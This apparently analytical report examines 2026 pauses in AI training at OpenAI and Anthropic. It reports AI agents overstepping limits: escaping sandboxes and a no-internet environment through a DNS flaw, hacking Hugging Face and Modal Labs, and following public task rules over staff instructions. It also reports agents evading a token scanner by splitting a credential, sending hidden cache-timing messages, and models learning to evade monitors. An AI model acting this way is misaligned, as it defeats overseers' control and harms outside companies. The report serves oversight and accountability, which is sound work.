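| Anthropic: first training stage of its next model | November to January at the earliest | 26 October | Satisfaction with safety and security progress |

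### Staff use of a long-running model

The first pause concerned a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the problems that appeared during limited internal use.

In one test, staff asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The task's public instructions for entrants were to submit their work to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in it and then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used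 it.

In the other case, the model tried to recover private solutions submitted by other systems. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

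This is OpenAI's fullest account of how it resolved a pause, since it explains the fault, the changes and the test. But the test provides limited evidence, because OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. Even if staff had replayed 20 situations and the monitor had missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could be as high as 14 per cent.

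The severity ratings are also questionable. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. An assessor should rate this near miss by what the command could have done, even if the machine held nothing important.

The monitor is a soft stop because the user can resume a session it has paused after deciding that the alarm was false. OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Fewer false alarms should make users take the remaining ones more seriously, but OpenAI would need to re-examine a sample of resumed sessions to find out whether the adjustments also removed true alarms.

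### The August pauses

On 21 July, the day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one and restarted those that could run safely under new controls. A significant number were still paused in mid-August.

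OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training through trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. By then, doubts about Astra's hacking ability had given OpenAI a second reason for caution.

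The announcement left the dates of the two-week pause unclear. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company "is pausing some model work". It is also unclear whether OpenAI chose two weeks in advance or restarted when the repairs were finished, which matters because a pause of fixed length can end before the fault is repaired.

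Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to train smaller models, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September.

OpenAI introduced a stricter rule for individual alarms. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they must pause the activity, even if they are unsure whether the alarm is real. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls this an automatic pause, but OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", so people still have to carry it out.

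OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. A model could therefore have an hour before anyone stops it, which is as long as the earlier model took to find a hole in its sandbox. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so researchers who are short of computing power will have a lasting reason to want less monitoring.

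### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India. It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

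Teams of OpenAI's agents then attacked the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that isolate a model from the physical machine. They could also send each other hidden messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI had kept some connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

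One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version at the time, so users remained exposed.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had patched software and tightened its network restrictions. In the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

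This standard depends on the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. These findings do not show that the flaw was still present on 1 October. An outside check before the restart would still have been useful because OpenAI had designed the environment, attacked it and judged the results itself.

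OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Outsiders therefore had reason to believe for 22 days that the pause was still in force, twice as long as the pause lasted. A competitor deciding in mid-October whether to slow down would have been relying on out-of-date information.

On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said in October that it used such documents in deciding whether training could proceed, but its announcement did not identify the document used for the restart or the person who accepted it.

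The ban on live internet access during training outlasted the pause. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those improvements.

Little is known about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public launch planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Neither account gives a test that the model must pass or a date for the next decision.

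### Anthropic's pauses

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and had briefly paused its own tests. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* attributes the pause in external tests to three incidents disclosed in July. Nolan attributes the training pause to two incidents, one of which occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

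Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some risky environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria are a kind of release condition, although Axios does not list them.

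On 14 August, about two weeks before this disclosure, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its own training pause was probably in force then or had just ended. The argument and the pause are compatible, because a company can pause some environments without stopping all work on a model. But anyone relying on the public debate would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

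In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that no incident had prompted. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, and that the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

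Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a legal requirement. What people do during the wait may matter more than its length. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that no outsider can check the pretraining delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The commentator accepts that something was probably postponed, since a share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, but it doesn't let outsiders tell whether the security work is finished when training starts.

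### A working stop, or a restart without a resolution

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing AI development does not mean a fixed delay. On this view, two weeks is long enough only if the work is finished.

The September halt is the best evidence for her reading. The model had reached a chatbot, which is far less serious than hacking a company, but OpenAI still stopped other work on its most capable models. NASA, by contrast, kept flying after gas damaged an O-ring on a flight that landed safely. OpenAI also used a harder test before the October restart than it had for the long-running model, since its strongest models were actively trying to break out.

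The sequence of events supports a less favourable reading. OpenAI restored access to the long-running model, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused training and restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later another model reached the internet. The weaknesses were different, but each time a model got past a barrier that OpenAI had trusted.

One reason may be that OpenAI's fixes covered too little of its work. Its July account dealt with staff use of one model, while the Hugging Face breach happened during a hacking test with the usual safety guardrails removed. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test that used tools. Marshall made a similar mistake when it put a constraint on the shuttle's nozzle joint but not on the field joint.

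The number of incidents cannot settle the question, because better monitoring finds escapes that would previously have gone unnoticed. A quiet period after a repair is also weak evidence that it worked. Suppose escapes happen every ten weeks on average, roughly the gap between the Hugging Face breach and the September incident. A repair that did nothing would still have a 67 per cent chance of being followed by four quiet weeks. That chance falls to 5 per cent only for a quiet period of about 30 weeks, by which time the company would probably be training a different model.

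OpenAI's internal records could distinguish the two readings much sooner.

| Record | Would suggest a working stop | Would suggest a restart without a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| History of the DNS mistake | Nobody knew of it in August, or someone introduced it later | Staff had listed it and restarted anyway |
| Restart conditions | Staff wrote them before the repairs and kept to them | Staff wrote or loosened them near the restart date |
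| Requests to restart | The approver refused some | The approver accepted all of them, including weak ones |
| Alarms dismissed as false | A later check of a random sample finds few real breaches | The sample contains many real breaches |
| Workloads still on hold | Each has an owner and a specific fault to fix | Staff moved them back without the required changes |

The history of the DNS mistake would probably be the most informative. If reviewers examined that part of the network in August and missed the fault, OpenAI needed better inspection. If they found it and accepted it to save time, they did what Kaiser did when it closed reports on faulty pipe hangers.

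Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His criticism is compatible with Toner's praise, since one good decision to stop does not by itself give anyone a reason to expect another.

### How an AI pause differs from a stop in industry

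At Diablo Canyon, the regulator suspended the licence and decided what the company had to do to get it back, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions and judge when they have met them. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety organisation Fathom, as saying that how long these efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

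Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have access similar to an employee's. They could check the dates of a pause and whether the promised work happened. But they will have less power than the inspector who releases a repaired bracket unless they can also refuse a restart.

AI companies also worry about what competitors do during a pause. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and a two-week pause about 15 per cent. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. According to Axios, the signatories said that intense competition kept any one company from slowing down alone.

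Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Whether Axios is right affects what good records can achieve. Suppose a company values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Competitor pauses | Competitor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2 | 1 |

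If *q* is the chance that the competitor really pauses, pausing is worth 3*q* on average and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is better when *q* is above one half. A trustworthy public record could raise *q* above that level by convincing each company that the other has stopped.

Now suppose that continuing while the competitor pauses is worth 4 instead of 2. Continuing is then worth 1 + 3*q*, which is always more than the 3*q* from pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even with perfect records, a company would have no reason to pause without a law or some other penalty.

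The 2026 pauses show that companies can afford to stop some work unilaterally, at least briefly. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise was not necessarily a reward for caution. A longer pause that delayed products would be a harder test.

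Faults in AI models can be much harder to inspect than a misplaced hole. An engineer can find, correct and test a faulty DNS setting, but a tendency to get round restrictions has no single location in the model and may appear only in some situations. OpenAI said in its September post that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

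Training can also make the fault harder to detect, because a model, unlike a cracked bracket, can change in response to how it is inspected. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. A company that has retrained a model after an incident should therefore test it with at least one monitor that was not used in the retraining.

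Software is in some ways easier to inspect than hardware. A company can copy a model, run it thousands of times in the situation that caused the trouble and keep a complete log of its actions, whereas NASA could not repeatedly launch Challenger at 26°F to measure how often the joint failed.

### A record of a paused training run

A usable record would let a competent outsider work out what stopped, why, and what changed before it resumed. The September halt shows how much of this a company can already disclose and what is still missing.

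| Entry | What to record | Public account of the September halt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, when it began, and who or what detected it | A DNS mistake let a model reach a chatbot on 20 September |
| Scope | Every run, model and kind of work on hold, with any exemptions | A broad description, without a list of runs |
| Restart condition | A test with a pass mark, dated before the repairs begin | Confidence in additional safeguards |
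| Resolution | Each fault, its cause, the repair and the result of a new test | Several kinds of fault and repair, with few individual cases |
| Accepted faults | Anything left unrepaired, the reason, and when permission expires | No list |
| Decision | The approver's name and manager, the evidence, and any objections | No named approver |
| Restart | The date, what resumed first, and what stayed on hold | 1 October, made public on 23 October, with live internet access still blocked |
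| Follow-up | The next check, and what would stop the run again | Continuous attacks on the environment, without a stated limit |

The restart condition needs the most care. A company might require 300 attempted break-outs without a success, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of escape per attempt is below 1 per cent. But a run with 1,000 independent sessions and a 1 per cent chance of escape in each would almost certainly have at least one escape. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any escape during the run is below 5 per cent, the company would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

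This overstates the danger if the test agents are trying to escape and most models in training are not, and understates it if the model in training is better at escaping than the agents that tested its environment. The record should therefore name the attacking models and include a comparison with the model about to be trained. The company should also test the monitors and the shutdown system separately, so that the decision to restart does not depend on the sandbox alone.

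Suppose a company had kept such a record in September. On the first day, the safety team would have written that training could restart only after engineers had removed the DNS route and checked every other connection out of the environment. The monitors would also have to detect a set of planted escape attempts within five minutes, and operators would have to shut down a test run on command. If the monitors missed one attempt, the approver could refuse the restart or grant a waiver explaining why the remaining protections were good enough for a particular run.

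The company could not publish all of this immediately, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It could still publish the scope, the restart condition and the approver's name on the day of the pause, and announce the restart on the day it happened. It could give the technical details to an embedded evaluator at once and publish them after the repairs, with any deletions marked.

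The evaluator should receive a dated copy of the restart condition before repairs begin, and a dated copy of every later change. If, on the night before the restart, staff drop the requirement for a five-minute alarm, the evaluator can ask what they learned that made the alarm unnecessary.
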